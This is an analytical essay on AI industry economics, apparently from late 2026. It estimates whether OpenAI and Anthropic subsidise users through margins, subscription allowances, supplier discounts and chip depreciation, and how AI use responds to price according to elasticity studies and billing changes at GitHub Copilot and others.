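Serving free users cost the remaining $4.3 billion or so. ChatGPT had nearly 900 million weekly users by December, so this comes to roughly $5 a year each. The actual cost per user was probably higher, because ChatGPT had fewer users for most of the year. OpenAI projects advertising revenue of $2 per free user in 2026 and up to $15 by 2030. At today's cost per user, the free tier would still lose money this year but could cover its costs before the end of the decade. That assumes free users don't start using much more computing, for instance by giving long tasks to agents.

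Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, was an even clearer case of selling below cost. Sevilla and colleagues describe it as heavily subsidized to start a new social network. They estimate that its users made about 330 million videos in 2025, at a cost to OpenAI of about $250 million. The app brought in very little revenue, though its cost was small compared with that of free ChatGPT accounts.

### Why Anthropic's computing bill gives no gross margin

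In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion and its compute and infrastructure expense was $9.86 billion. The difference is 42 percent of revenue, but this isn't a gross margin because the expense also covers computing for research. The gross margin depends on how much of the expense was for serving customers.

| Share of third-quarter compute that served customers | Cost of serving them | Revenue left over |
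|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $2.5bn | 85% |
| One third | $3.3bn | 81% |
| Half | $4.9bn | 71% |
| Two thirds | $6.6bn | 61% |
| All of it | $9.9bn | 42% |

The last row is a lower bound, because Anthropic can't have used more computing to serve its customers than it bought. Its customers as a group therefore paid for at least the computing they used. Other direct costs, such as customer support and cloud platforms' commissions, would lower every figure in the right-hand column.

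Anthropic's October prospectus helps narrow the range for the first half of the year. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research took most of the $8.9 billion computing bill and that serving customers took less than a third. That is less than $3 billion against revenue of $16.3 billion, a margin of more than 80 percent on computing. *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* (Palazzolo) gives a higher figure of 85 percent. If that is a margin on serving compute, it would mean that serving customers took about 27 percent of the bill.

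Anthropic had to decide how to divide its chip costs between serving customers and research, which isn't always obvious because the same chip may serve users by day and run experiments at night. A company could also either count computing for free accounts as a cost of serving customers or leave it out. A margin above 80 percent that excluded free users would be comparable with OpenAI's 66 percent for paying users, but not with its 33 percent overall.

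Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) lacked this split and inferred a much lower gross margin for Anthropic from computing data, about 44 percent for the second quarter. Anthropic later reported that it spent 48 percent of that quarter's revenue on compute of every kind. Even if all of that compute had served customers, 52 percent of revenue would have remained before other direct costs, so PitchBook's estimate could be right only if those costs were substantial. Tunguz compared revenue of about $50 million per megawatt of computing power with a cost of $10 million to $15 million. That implies a margin of 70 to 80 percent, much closer to the range the split supports.

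Anthropic once sold below serving cost. Tunguz puts its gross margin at −94 percent in 2024, meaning it spent $1.94 on serving customers for each dollar they paid, and at 40 to 50 percent in 2025. The rise to over 80 percent by mid-2026 is so steep that some of it may come from a change of definition. Even so, a company can stop losing money on each sale within a year or two, so an early loss is poor evidence that the price has to rise.

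Anthropic's "compute efficiency" ratio, revenue divided by compute expense, is a worse guide. It rose from 0.69 in late 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, as Tully reports, and then fell to 1.72. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the prospectus, traces the ratio back to early 2025, when Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. The ratio can change that much with no change in price, so its rise doesn't show that customers lost a large discount. A company that sells $100 of AI and spends $20 on serving it and $150 on research computing has a ratio of 0.59. If sales grow tenfold and research spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 2.86, even though the price and the cost of serving each customer haven't changed.

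### API prices and the open-model check

Developers who pay by the token are the least likely to receive a subsidy, because the seller charges them for each additional request. The prices of open-weight models provide an outside check on whether token prices cover costs. Goedecke argues that the 87 cents hosts charge per million output tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is close to its serving cost. Anthropic's prices are many times higher. The table shows how much more its models would have to cost to serve than DeepSeek-V4-Pro before those prices no longer covered the cost. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that hosts charge only half of what they spend.

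| Model | Price per million output tokens | Times DeepSeek's cost at which the price stops covering serving | The same, if hosts charge half their cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | 11 | 6 |
| Opus 5.5 | $20 | 23 | 11 |
| Fable 5.1 | $50 | 57 | 29 |

Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so they may well be several times as expensive to run as DeepSeek's. But a factor of 23 seems unlikely for Opus. Open models can be very large too. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which hosts such as Fireworks sell, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Sacra.

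The check has a weak point, which is that it assumes the hosts cover their own costs. Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026) reports that two of them, Together AI and Fireworks, have each passed $1 billion in annualized revenue. That shows demand, but a host can also raise revenue by selling below cost if investors cover the loss. PitchBook thinks lenders are covering such losses for the cheapest sellers. Its view matters a great deal for whether DeepSeek's price will last, but less for Anthropic's, because the last column of the table already assumes that hosts lose half their costs, and the price of Opus still leaves a wide gap.

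Comparing output prices alone is also crude. Writing a token takes more computing than reading one, which PitchBook says is why Opus costs five times as much per output token as per input token. But an agent working through a large codebase reads far more than it writes. Epoch AI, which modelled the cost of serving another open model, Kimi K2.6, expects this kind of long-context work to strain the supply of computing most. A host's average price for short chats would understate the cost of an agent's work.

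Some API models may still sell below serving cost. One candidate is GPT-5.6 Luna, whose price OpenAI cut by 80 percent. If Luna had a 75 percent margin before the cut, a dollar's worth of tokens cost 25 cents to serve, and the same tokens now sell for 20 cents. OpenAI loses money on each request unless the old margin was at least 80 percent or it found a cheaper way to run the model.

### Subscriptions and the $14,000 allowance

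The strongest evidence of selling below cost concerns flat-rate plans. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, the research firm that employs Patel, measured how much use a $200 monthly plan allowed and valued it at API prices. A Claude plan allowed up to $8,000 of use and a ChatGPT plan up to $14,000. Much of the talk of a 40-fold or 70-fold subsidy is based on these figures.

The cost to the seller is lower than the API value by the API margin, which SemiAnalysis assumed to be 75 percent. On that assumption a subscriber who used the whole Claude allowance would cost Anthropic $2,000 a month, and one who used the whole ChatGPT allowance would cost OpenAI $3,500. Both are still large losses on a fee of $200. Most subscribers, however, don't use everything they are allowed. The plan breaks even at the share of the allowance whose serving cost equals the fee:

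break-even share = fee ÷ (API value of the allowance × (1 − API margin))

This gives 200 ÷ (8,000 × 0.25), or 10 percent, for Claude and 5.7 percent for ChatGPT. The result is sensitive to the margin, so the table repeats the calculation with margins of 40 percent, close to what Anthropic projected for 2025, and 85 percent, the figure in Palazzolo's title.

| Assumed API margin | Claude: cost of the full allowance | Claude: break-even use | ChatGPT: cost of the full allowance | ChatGPT: break-even use |
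|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $1,200 | 16.7% | $2,100 | 9.5% |
| 75% | $2,000 | 10% | $3,500 | 5.7% |
| 40% | $4,800 | 4.2% | $8,400 | 2.4% |

If the margin on API prices is 75 percent, either company breaks even on a $200 plan when the subscriber uses $800 worth of tokens at those prices. At a 40 percent margin, the break-even point is $333. Both companies can change their allowances, so the percentages of the allowance may soon be out of date, but the break-even point in dollars depends only on the fee and the margin.

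Whether a plan makes money depends on the average cost per subscriber. Suppose that most Claude subscribers on the $200 plan use 3 percent of the allowance and a few use all of it. With a 75 percent margin, light users cost $60 a month each and heavy users $2,000, so the plan makes money if fewer than about 7 percent of subscribers are heavy users. With a 40 percent margin, the limit is just over 1 percent. Programmers who leave agents running overnight could plausibly make up more than 1 percent of the people who pay $200 a month for a coding tool. The companies don't publish the usage data that would show whether they make up more than 7 percent.

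API value can also overstate the sales OpenAI gives up, since few people who use $14,000 of tokens on a subscription would buy them at that price. Anthropic and others also give API discounts for input that the model has already processed and for work that can wait. An agent sends much of the same text repeatedly, so counting all its tokens at list price would overstate the value of its use.

When chips are scarce, API value is a better measure of what the seller gives up, because a subscriber's request may displace one for which a developer would have paid full price. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in the third quarter, when it had to rent computing capacity at short notice and high prices. Each additional subscriber request then probably cost it well above the average.

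The prospectus allows a rough test of whether Anthropic's subscriptions lose money as a group. Sacra estimates that they bring in 21 percent of revenue, which would be $3.4 billion for the first half of 2026. Downing's share implies that less than $3 billion of computing served customers. If so, subscriptions would have covered their serving cost even if subscribers had used all of that computing. Megalaa and colleagues attribute 40 percent of inference computing to subscriptions, which would give subscriptions a margin of about 65 percent and API sales about 86 percent.

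The margin is thinner under the lower estimate from Megalaa and colleagues, in which subscriptions bring in only 10 percent of revenue. In that case, subscriptions earned $1.6 billion in the half-year and cost up to $1.2 billion to serve, a margin of at least 27 percent. They would lose money if they used more than 55 percent of the computing that went to customers. So the evidence fits a business in which subscriptions as a whole cover their serving cost, while the heaviest subscribers receive computing worth many times their fee. In such a business, the subsidy comes more from light users than from investors.

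### Discounts from suppliers

All these margins are based on the prices AI companies actually pay for computing, so the discount that Microsoft reportedly gives OpenAI would make OpenAI's margins look better than they are. The size of the discount isn't public. If Microsoft supplied 81 percent of OpenAI's inference in 2025, the same as its share of OpenAI's direct costs, and charged 25 percent less than other customers would pay, OpenAI's inference would have cost $11.2 billion at the ordinary price instead of $8.8 billion. Its gross margin would then have been 15 percent instead of 33. If the discount were about 38 percent, the gross margin at the ordinary price would be zero. For paying users alone, adjusting for a 25 percent discount reduces the margin only from 66 to 56 percent, and the discount would have to be 70 percent before OpenAI would be serving those users at a loss at the ordinary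 price.

A discount that large is hard to believe. Microsoft may also be taking part of its payment for the computing through its share of OpenAI's revenue or its stake in the company. Some of the 81 percent may be that revenue share, in which case Microsoft supplied less of the computing than the calculation assumes and the discount would matter less.

Anthropic's suppliers are also investors. Google, for example, has put money into the company and will provide at least $121.3 billion of cloud computing, according to Sacra. Anthropic pays less under such long contracts than under short-term ones. Part of the difference is an ordinary discount for commitment, because a supplier can build a data centre more cheaply when it knows someone will rent it. Another part could be a special discount from a shareholder, and the accounts don't separate the two. However, Anthropic's third-quarter bill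 also included $5.0 billion of expensive short-term computing that it hopes to replace, so its current costs may overstate what serving customers will cost later.

### How long the chips last

Cloud companies may also be undercharging without meaning to. When a company buys a chip, it spreads the recorded cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which is called depreciation. The researchers Kshirsagar and Chen regard long depreciation schedules as a hidden subsidy to AI. If a company spreads the cost over six years but the chip is worth little after three, its reported cost in the early years is too low, and a rent that seems profitable may not cover the price of the chip.

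Epoch AI puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Tully writes that chips and other equipment account for around 80 percent of a data centre's cost. The table uses an assumed life of 15 years for the remaining fifth and leaves out the cost of borrowing.

| Useful life of the equipment | Yearly cost of the data centre | Compared with six years |
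|---|---|---|
| Six years | $6.5bn | – |
| Four years | $9.0bn | +39% |
| Three years | $11.5bn | +78% |

If OpenAI's suppliers had set their prices assuming that equipment lasts six years, but it lasted four, the true cost of OpenAI's inference in 2025 would have been $12.2 billion and its gross margin about 7 percent. If the equipment lasted three years, the cost would have been $15.7 billion, more than OpenAI's revenue. The margin on paying users would have fallen to 52 percent with a four-year life and 39 percent with a three-year life. Depreciation therefore matters most for products with thin margins and for free accounts, whose cost would rise by the same proportion with no revenue to offset it.

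However, a chip can keep earning money after a better one appears. Its owner can move it from training or the newest models to smaller models and less urgent work, at a lower rent. How much lower depends on the supply of new chips. Anthropic's willingness to pay a premium for short-term computing in 2026 suggests that demand exceeded supply, which supports the value of old equipment. If supply caught up, rents on older chips could fall quickly, and six-year depreciation schedules would look optimistic.

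Cloud companies also set rents by what customers will pay, not by their depreciation schedules. A shorter schedule would change the profit they report but not the cash they receive. The schedule distorts prices only if the reported profit leads managers or lenders to build or finance more data centres than they otherwise would. The extra capacity would then push rents down, and the cloud companies' shareholders would bear the loss when the chips had to be written off early.

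Long leases move this risk to the AI company. Parekh reports that Anthropic's commitments include about $161 billion in five-year leases for systems built on Google's chips, or about $32 billion a year. If better hardware made these systems uncompetitive after three years, Anthropic would still owe the remaining payments, so each useful year would have cost it almost $54 billion. It would have to recover the extra cost from customers who could buy the same work for less from a rival with newer chips.

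## Usage data: how much AI use depends on low prices

Judging by the company accounts, most of the subsidy goes to free accounts and to the heaviest users of flat-rate plans, so ending it would reduce some kinds of AI use far more than others. The size of the measured drop would also depend on the adoption figure used, because the common ones count very different things.

### What adoption figures count

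ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but only about 50 million people paid for a consumer subscription. The programmer Willison (2026) compares these figures in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* and puts the paying share at 5.6 percent. The weekly total counts someone who asked a single question the same as someone who worked with ChatGPT every day. Most of the other 94 percent have never had to decide whether the service is worth paying for.

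Counts of paid seats, the subscriptions that companies buy for their staff, include employees who never log in but leave out free users and employees who use personal plans for work. Some surveys and expense trackers count every firm that spends anything on AI, so a company with one $20 subscription counts the same as one that spends millions.

Token totals can rise sharply without any new users, because an agent that rereads a large codebase at every step uses far more tokens than a person who chats. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) reports that weekly volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models through one account, grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion by October 2026.

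Suppose 100 firms each pay for ten seats, and a price rise leads every firm to drop two seats and the remaining staff to halve their use. Tokens fall by 60 percent and seats by 20 percent, but the number of paying firms doesn't change. Subsidies probably inflate that number least, since a company that finds AI useful will rarely give up its last subscription over a few dollars. Flat-rate plans inflate token totals most, because a subscriber below the limit pays nothing for extra use. The count of weekly users depends most on free accounts.

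### One seller's price and everyone's price

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure price elasticity in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They combined data from OpenRouter with records of how firms use models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but the elasticity estimate comes from OpenRouter. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more use, so simply comparing expensive and cheap models would be misleading. Instead, they compared companies that host the same open-weight model at different prices.

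For each host, model and day, they related the number of tokens sold to the price, adjusting for the host's speed, the delay before an answer starts and the length of text it accepts. Without adjusting for differences between models, a 1 percent higher price was associated with 0.55 percent less use. Holding the model constant raised the figure to 1.08 percent. Their preferred version also adjusts for lasting differences between hosts and day-to-day changes for each model. It gives 1.11 percent, with a standard error of 0.22 and a plausible range of about 0.7 to 1.5.

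This elasticity measures how many tokens one host loses when it charges more than other hosts for the same model, though people often quote it as the elasticity of demand for AI. For example, if ten hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day and one raises its price by 10 percent, that host might lose 10 million tokens, of which 8 million go to the other hosts and 2 million are no longer used. Total use falls from 1,000 million to 998 million. If all ten hosts raise their prices by 10 percent, customers gain nothing by switching, so each host loses only about 2 million tokens and total use falls by 2 percent. Each host faces an elasticity of 1.1, while the elasticity of the whole market is about 0.2.

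The split between 8 million and 2 million is hypothetical, and the data don't show the real one. But only the market-wide figure measures how much use a subsidy creates, because the end of cheap AI would be like all ten hosts raising their prices together. If a single company ended its discount, its customers could switch to another and total use might hardly change.

Demirer and colleagues say that the market-wide elasticity is substantially smaller than their estimate. They therefore conclude that the Jevons paradox, in which total spending on a resource rises as it becomes cheaper to use, is unlikely in the short run, because it requires a market elasticity above one. They say the response could be stronger over several years, since firms need time to decide how far to use AI. A subsidy's effect could likewise grow with time, and so could the loss of use after it ended.

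The estimate has other weaknesses. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host for the customer, partly by price, so some of the apparent price sensitivity comes from the software. The sample contains only open-weight models. Closed models such as Claude and GPT rarely change price (in 1.8 percent of weeks, against 5.5 percent for open-weight models), and their few sellers charge nearly the same, which leaves almost no price differences to compare. OpenRouter handles just under 1 percent of the inference market, according to Nagle and Yue (2025), and its customers are mostly developers who can easily change models. The data excludes ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, where subsidies are more likely.

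The 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version of the article by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis uses only OpenRouter data, and its abstract doesn't include an elasticity. The elasticity of 1.11 is therefore still a preliminary figure from the working paper.

The working paper also has some evidence on whether cheap models add to total use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. That month, Google also released Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models. Its use seemed to add to the total, with little loss to other leading models. This is consistent with low prices drawing in new work, but OpenRouter was growing quickly anyway, and the researchers could not rule out that other events that month caused the rise.

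### Other estimates of price elasticity

*State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2026), OpenRouter's own usage study, plotted each model's price against its use and found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. The study makes no causal claim, and differences in model quality distort the comparison badly. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but had around 45 percent more use. Developers were evidently paying for a better model, so the comparison is little help in predicting what they would do if Sonnet itself became more expensive.

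The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared tasks instead of models. It sorted requests to Anthropic's API using a US government list of occupational tasks and calculated the average cost of each task. After adjustment for the type of occupation and the way people worked with the model, a task that cost 1 percent more was 0.29 percent less common. Without those adjustments, the most-used tasks tended to cost more than others, and Anthropic concluded that capability seems to matter more than cost. Costs differed mainly because some tasks need more tokens or a more expensive model, so someone who avoids a long, expensive task might not respond in the same way to a higher price for a short one.

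In the newest estimate, published in December 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared model versions on OpenRouter while holding measured capability, speed and developer constant. The median version had an elasticity of about 0.7. They also looked for a price change unrelated to demand and tried the January 2025 launch of DeepSeek's very cheap models, but other companies barely changed their posted prices in response, so it didn't work as an experiment. When they instead tracked what happened after developers changed a model's list price, they estimated an elasticity of 0.87, with a range from 0.36 to 1.49.

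Their highest figures, between about 1.4 and 2, are mostly inferred from companies' profit margins. A profit-maximizing company raises its price until the customers it loses outweigh the extra revenue, so its margin depends on how sensitive its customers are to price. A typical gross margin of 73 percent implies an elasticity of around 1.4. But this assumes that AI companies set prices to maximize current profit. If they keep prices low to win customers, as the theory of switching costs suggests some would, their margins are smaller than customers would tolerate and the method overstates the elasticity.

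The figures for models and hosts all include customers who switch to another model, so they probably overstate the short-run response of the market as a whole. Many customers could also switch to cheaper models. Demirer and colleagues found that at least 90% of tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025 came from models well below the most capable ones on sale. Customers paid about $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimization and only $0.17 for translation. If prices rose generally, some customers would move to a cheaper model and use just as much AI.

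### How much of the growth came from falling prices

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of capability on OpenRouter fell by 71 percent a year, which made it about 27 times cheaper over the 32 months to October 2026. That would multiply use by about 38 at a price elasticity of 1.1, and by about 730 at an elasticity of 2. Weekly token volume grew by a factor of nearly 14,000, so even the higher elasticity leaves a 19-fold increase that prices don't explain. The likely causes are better models, agents that make many calls for one task, and new customers coming to OpenRouter. Subsidies can explain less of the growth than the full price decline can, because much of that decline came from efficiency gains.

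Use also kept growing when prices stopped falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tracks the price of a completed task and finds no overall decline in the seven months to July 2026, although growing discounts below list price could have hidden a decline. OpenRouter served over 100 trillion tokens from January to early December 2025. By October 2026 it was serving 164 trillion a week.

### Correcting for a discount

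An elasticity can turn a known subsidy into an estimate of the use that depends on it. If the elasticity is the same at every price, then:

use at full cost ÷ use today = (price ÷ cost)^elasticity

When the price is 60 percent of cost, removing the subsidy raises the price by 67 percent. At an elasticity of 0.3, use then falls by about 14 percent (1 − 0.6^0.3). At an elasticity of 1.1, it falls by 43 percent. Multiplying 67 percent by 1.1 would overstate that drop as 73 percent, because this shortcut works only for small price changes.

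| Elasticity | Where a figure of this size comes from | Fall in use if the price covers 90% of cost | 60% of cost | 10% of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Tasks on Anthropic's API | 3% | 14% | 50% |
| 0.7 | Model versions on OpenRouter | 7% | 30% | 80% |
| 1.1 | Hosts of the same open-weight model | 11% | 43% | 92% |
| 2.0 | Highest estimate by Zhang and colleagues | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The choice of elasticity matters little when the discount is small. Anthropic's revenue covered about 96 percent of its expenses in the first nine months of 2026, so charging full cost would cut its use by only about 4 percent at an elasticity of 1.1. OpenAI's revenue covered 38 percent of its costs in 2025, and the same calculation gives a fall in use of 25 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and 65 percent at 1.1. That range is too wide to be very useful. If API prices already exceed serving cost, as the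 accounts suggest, there is no subsidy to remove by that measure.

For a market-wide price rise, a figure well below 1.1 is more plausible in the first few months. The right figure could be higher over several years, but none of these studies measures it.

The formula assumes that cost per token stays the same as customers leave. Serving cost per token might stay roughly the same, but the same research spending would be spread over fewer subscribers. A company that raised prices to cover its full cost would then have to raise them again.

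### Why the formula fails for free users

Free users pay nothing, so their ratio of price to cost is zero. Zero raised to any positive power is zero, so the formula predicts that every free user would leave whether the new price was ten cents or $100. An elasticity describes the response to a percentage change in price, and a percentage change from zero is undefined.

For free users, the effect of a price depends instead on what share would pay it. If OpenAI closed its free tier and none of its 850 million free users subscribed, ChatGPT's weekly users would fall by 94 percent. If one in ten subscribed, it would have 135 million users, a fall of 85 percent. The 5.6 percent of users who pay now are a poor guide to that share, because they chose to pay for more than the free version offers, and some people who are content with the free version might pay a little to keep it.

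A free user costs OpenAI about $5 a year to serve, or some 40 cents a month, according to the estimate from its accounts. Many people would presumably think ChatGPT worth that much, but if they had to enter payment details, some would give up or choose a free competitor. Caoui (2025) estimates that the benefit of chatbots to the average user rose by $37 to $53 a month between 2024 and 2025. That estimate comes from tests in which people compared answers from different models without paying, so the dollar amounts depend heavily on the assumptions used to calculate them.

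Free access can also change what people use AI for. In late November 2025, some consumer apps began offering a model from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for free. Until then, programming had often made up more than 80 percent of xAI's tokens on OpenRouter. According to *State of AI*, the shares of technology questions, role-play and academic work then rose noticeably, probably because many non-developers had started using the model. A forecaster who treated those tokens like the earlier ones would have mistaken the effect of a promotion for growing demand.

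AI companies seem more likely to fund free accounts with advertising, or to tighten their usage limits, than to close them. The number of users might then hardly change while each person can do less.

Flat-rate plans cause a similar difficulty. If a $20 subscription rises to $33, a subscriber who stays has no reason to use it less, because the next request still costs nothing. The formula can then apply to the number of subscribers but not to their tokens. If a plan instead switches from a flat fee to metered use, the monthly fee may stay the same, but the price of one more request goes from zero to the full rate.

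### Metered coding tools

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, switched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, from charging by the request to charging by the token, at each model's API price, on June 1, 2026. A monthly fee now buys an equal amount of credit, which is $10 on the Pro plan and $39 on the Pro+ plan. The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot switches to token-based billing in June 2026* adds that automatic code completions remain unmetered and that all plan fees stayed the same.

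Some users complained at once. Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026) collected posts from people who said they had used up a month's credit in less than a day. But *Copilot切换按量计费拉动需求，6月GitHub创史上最佳月度业绩* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that GitHub's technology chief, Vladimir Fedorov, told staff later that month that use had surged and June was the best month in the company's history, though he gave no figures.

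If he was referring mainly to revenue, a record month is weak evidence about use. A subscriber who used $50 of tokens for a $10 fee might cut back to $30 of tokens and pay the full $30. Use would fall by 40 percent while GitHub's revenue from that person tripled.

If use really did rise, there were several reasons besides price. GitHub gave business customers extra credit from June to August and had promised to loosen its usage limits once metering began. Neowin's *It's official* reports that GitHub had also paused new sign-ups for individual plans before the change, so some of the new demand may have come from people who had been waiting to join. Annual subscribers kept the old billing until their plans ran out, so not everyone had metered billing in June. The record month therefore doesn't show that customers are indifferent to price, though it makes a collapse in use unlikely.

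In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, reported that the credits used by GitHub's agent features had more than doubled. The number of Copilot customers who pay for metered credits had grown by over 75 percent in a quarter, according to Millward's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (2026). Some of that growth must come from customers who began paying for use that a flat fee had covered.

The end of the extra credits for businesses on August 31 provides a better test. The allowance for each Business seat fell from $30 to $19, and for each Enterprise seat from $70 to $39, according to DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026). The seat prices didn't change. An employee on a Business seat who used $30 of credit in August would cost the company $30 for the same usage in September, up from $19, while one who used less than $19 would cost the same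 as before. Comparing the two groups before and after September 1 would show how companies respond to a price rise, without a change of product or billing system affecting the result. Microsoft's figures combine July to September, so they can't be used for this comparison.

Microsoft has been more cautious with its office software. Millward reports that the company has again postponed making metered billing the default for new Microsoft 365 Copilot Business subscriptions sold through partners, this time until early 2027, after those partners asked for more time.

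Cursor, an AI code editor, moved its plans to an allowance priced at API rates in 2025. In October 2026, a subscriber on its $200 plan complained that one small task had used about 21 percent of a month's allowance. The comment appears in TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), a collection of forum posts that includes similar complaints about Copilot, some from people who said they were cancelling. TokenPlans warns that the collection is not a survey or a measurement, and satisfied customers seldom post. Newer models and longer agent runs also use up a fixed dollar allowance faster, so customers can reach their limit sooner even when the seller has changed nothing.

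### Smaller allowances at the same price

OpenAI resumed selling its $200 ChatGPT plan in late September 2026 with half the previous usage allowance, Pyyny (2026) reports in *OpenAI raivostutti maksavat asiakkaansa*, an article on the Finnish site AfterDawn. This doubled the price per token for subscribers who used the whole allowance but changed nothing for those who used less than half. TokenPlans quotes one subscriber who called it a price rise in disguise.

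A fall in use after such a change wouldn't be a measure of price elasticity, because users who had reached the old limit would have to halve their use on that plan however much they valued the service. They could still buy more elsewhere, so estimating how much they wanted the lost half would require data on how many paid API prices for it or took out another subscription.

Anthropic raised its usage limits for individual subscribers in May 2026, after it agreed to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Its Enterprise plan used to include enough use for a typical working day, but Willison reports that it now costs $20 per seat plus API prices for everything an employee uses, and that existing customers have been finding out as they renew their contracts. OpenAI moved its business plans for Codex, its coding agent, to API-based rates in April. In 30 days, Willison used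 $2,180 worth of tokens on two personal plans that cost $200 together. A company paying API prices would pay nearly 11 times as much for the same work.

New models arrived in the same month with higher API prices. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, and Willison puts the effective price increase for Claude Opus 4.7 at about 40 percent. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about 2.5 times that of the first. The price increase on one model couldn't produce that alone, so customers almost certainly used more tokens, although the end of the business discounts must also have added to revenue. Companies probably accepted the new prices because coding agents had become much better since November 2025.

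### Budgets that ran out

Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, disclosed that the company had spent its entire 2026 AI budget within the first few months of the year, mostly on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Critics of AI spending took this as a sign that companies can't afford AI at its real price. Willison thinks it shows that the product sells. Uber set the budget in 2025, and in his view Claude Code became really good only that November, so Uber could hardly have predicted how much its engineers would use it.

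Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to link the share of code written with Claude Code, which he put at 25 percent in one quarter, to more useful features for customers. Without that link, he said, the company's AI spending becomes harder to justify.

Uber's engineers don't pay for the tokens they use, so even when Uber pays API prices, their use of Claude Code can keep growing until a manager sets a limit. A company may therefore respond to prices only when it sets its next budget, which is one reason to expect elasticities measured over days or weeks to miss part of the response.

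Microsoft may be an early example of that delayed response. It began cancelling its engineers' Claude Code licences before its financial year ended on June 30, and sources told The Verge that money was one reason. But Microsoft also wanted its engineers to use its own coding agent, so it might have cancelled them at any price. Neither company had stopped using AI coding tools, and total corporate spending on AI was still rising in early 2026, according to Ramp data cited by Axios.

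### Price cuts

Prices for consumers, by contrast, fell in mid-2026. Google reduced its cheapest AI subscription from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June, a month after it lowered its top plan from $250 to $200, PYMNTS reports. Google would need about 60 percent more subscribers on the cheap plan to bring in the same revenue. PYMNTS describes a market in which subscriber growth had slowed, so Google may have cut the price because demand was weak, and slow growth afterwards wouldn't prove that price doesn't matter. Google also doubled the cheap plan's storage, so some people who joined at the lower price may have wanted the storage more than the AI model.

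Some API prices rose after customers had arrived, as critics of cheap AI expect. Zhang and colleagues identify two heavily used models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose developers raised a promotional launch price once adoption was established, in July 2025 and August 2026 respectively. Such cases seem to be unusual, because list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of the weeks in their data, and prices of major models rose about as often as they fell. Their elasticity estimate of 0.87 comes from price changes like these among closed models. At that elasticity, a 50 percent price rise would reduce a model's use by about 30 percent, but some of the lost customers would have switched to another model.

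### Free years in India

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, and in November it began offering new subscribers the first year free. The earliest of these free years ended in November 2026, so the first people to accept the offer have only just had to choose between paying and returning to the free version.

Renewal rates will be hard to interpret. People who decline to pay can keep using ChatGPT's free tier or switch to a competitor that is still free. In late 2025, for instance, the mobile operator Jio began offering its customers 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, which runs into 2027. AI use could therefore barely fall even if few people renew. A high renewal rate might partly reflect automatic payments that people forgot to cancel.

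Interpreting the renewal rate also requires an estimate of how many people would have paid without the offer. Suppose that out of 100 people who took the free year, four would have paid 399 rupees from the start, and six pay at the end. The offer gained OpenAI two lasting customers, but OpenAI had to serve 100 people for a year and lost the fees that four of them would have paid. Anyone who treated all 100 as paid demand during the free year would have overstated it by a factor of 25.

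## Switching data and surveys: how hard it is to leave an AI supplier

A ChatGPT subscriber in India who doesn't want to pay when the free year ends can switch to Gemini the same day. A company that has built its customer service around one model may need weeks or months to switch, because it has to test a new model on its own work, reconnect its software and get the new supplier approved. The cost of that work affects how much a supplier can raise its price before customers leave.

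Most public data on switching come from marketplaces where developers can change models by editing one line of code. Models there lose market share to newer ones within weeks, which suggests that switching is easy. But in 2025 buyers on the largest of these marketplaces paid several times more for closed models, whose makers keep the parameters secret, than for open-weight models with similar test scores. Either something kept those buyers from switching, or the closed models were better in ways the tests didn't measure.

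### What a customer has to redo

Developers adjust their instructions to a model, called prompts, until it gives good results, and they write tests that catch its typical mistakes. Another model may misread the same prompts and make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that buyers must test a new model on their own work before they save any money, and that large buyers recover the cost of testing much sooner. Suppose retesting costs $40,000 and a rival charges 30 percent less. A company that spends $200,000 a month on AI would recover the cost in three weeks. One that spends $2,000 a month would need more than five years, or almost seven months if its retesting cost a tenth as much.

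Staying with a supplier also takes work, because AI companies withdraw old models. Zhang and colleagues found that the median version stays on sale for 16 months. If moving to the supplier's next model costs a customer $30,000 and moving to a rival's costs $40,000, leaving at that point costs only $10,000 more than staying. The gap is wider for customers who have fine-tuned a model, or trained it further on their own data. They can move a fine-tuned open-weight model to another host, but not a closed one. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives this as one reason a company can depend on a single supplier even when several compete.

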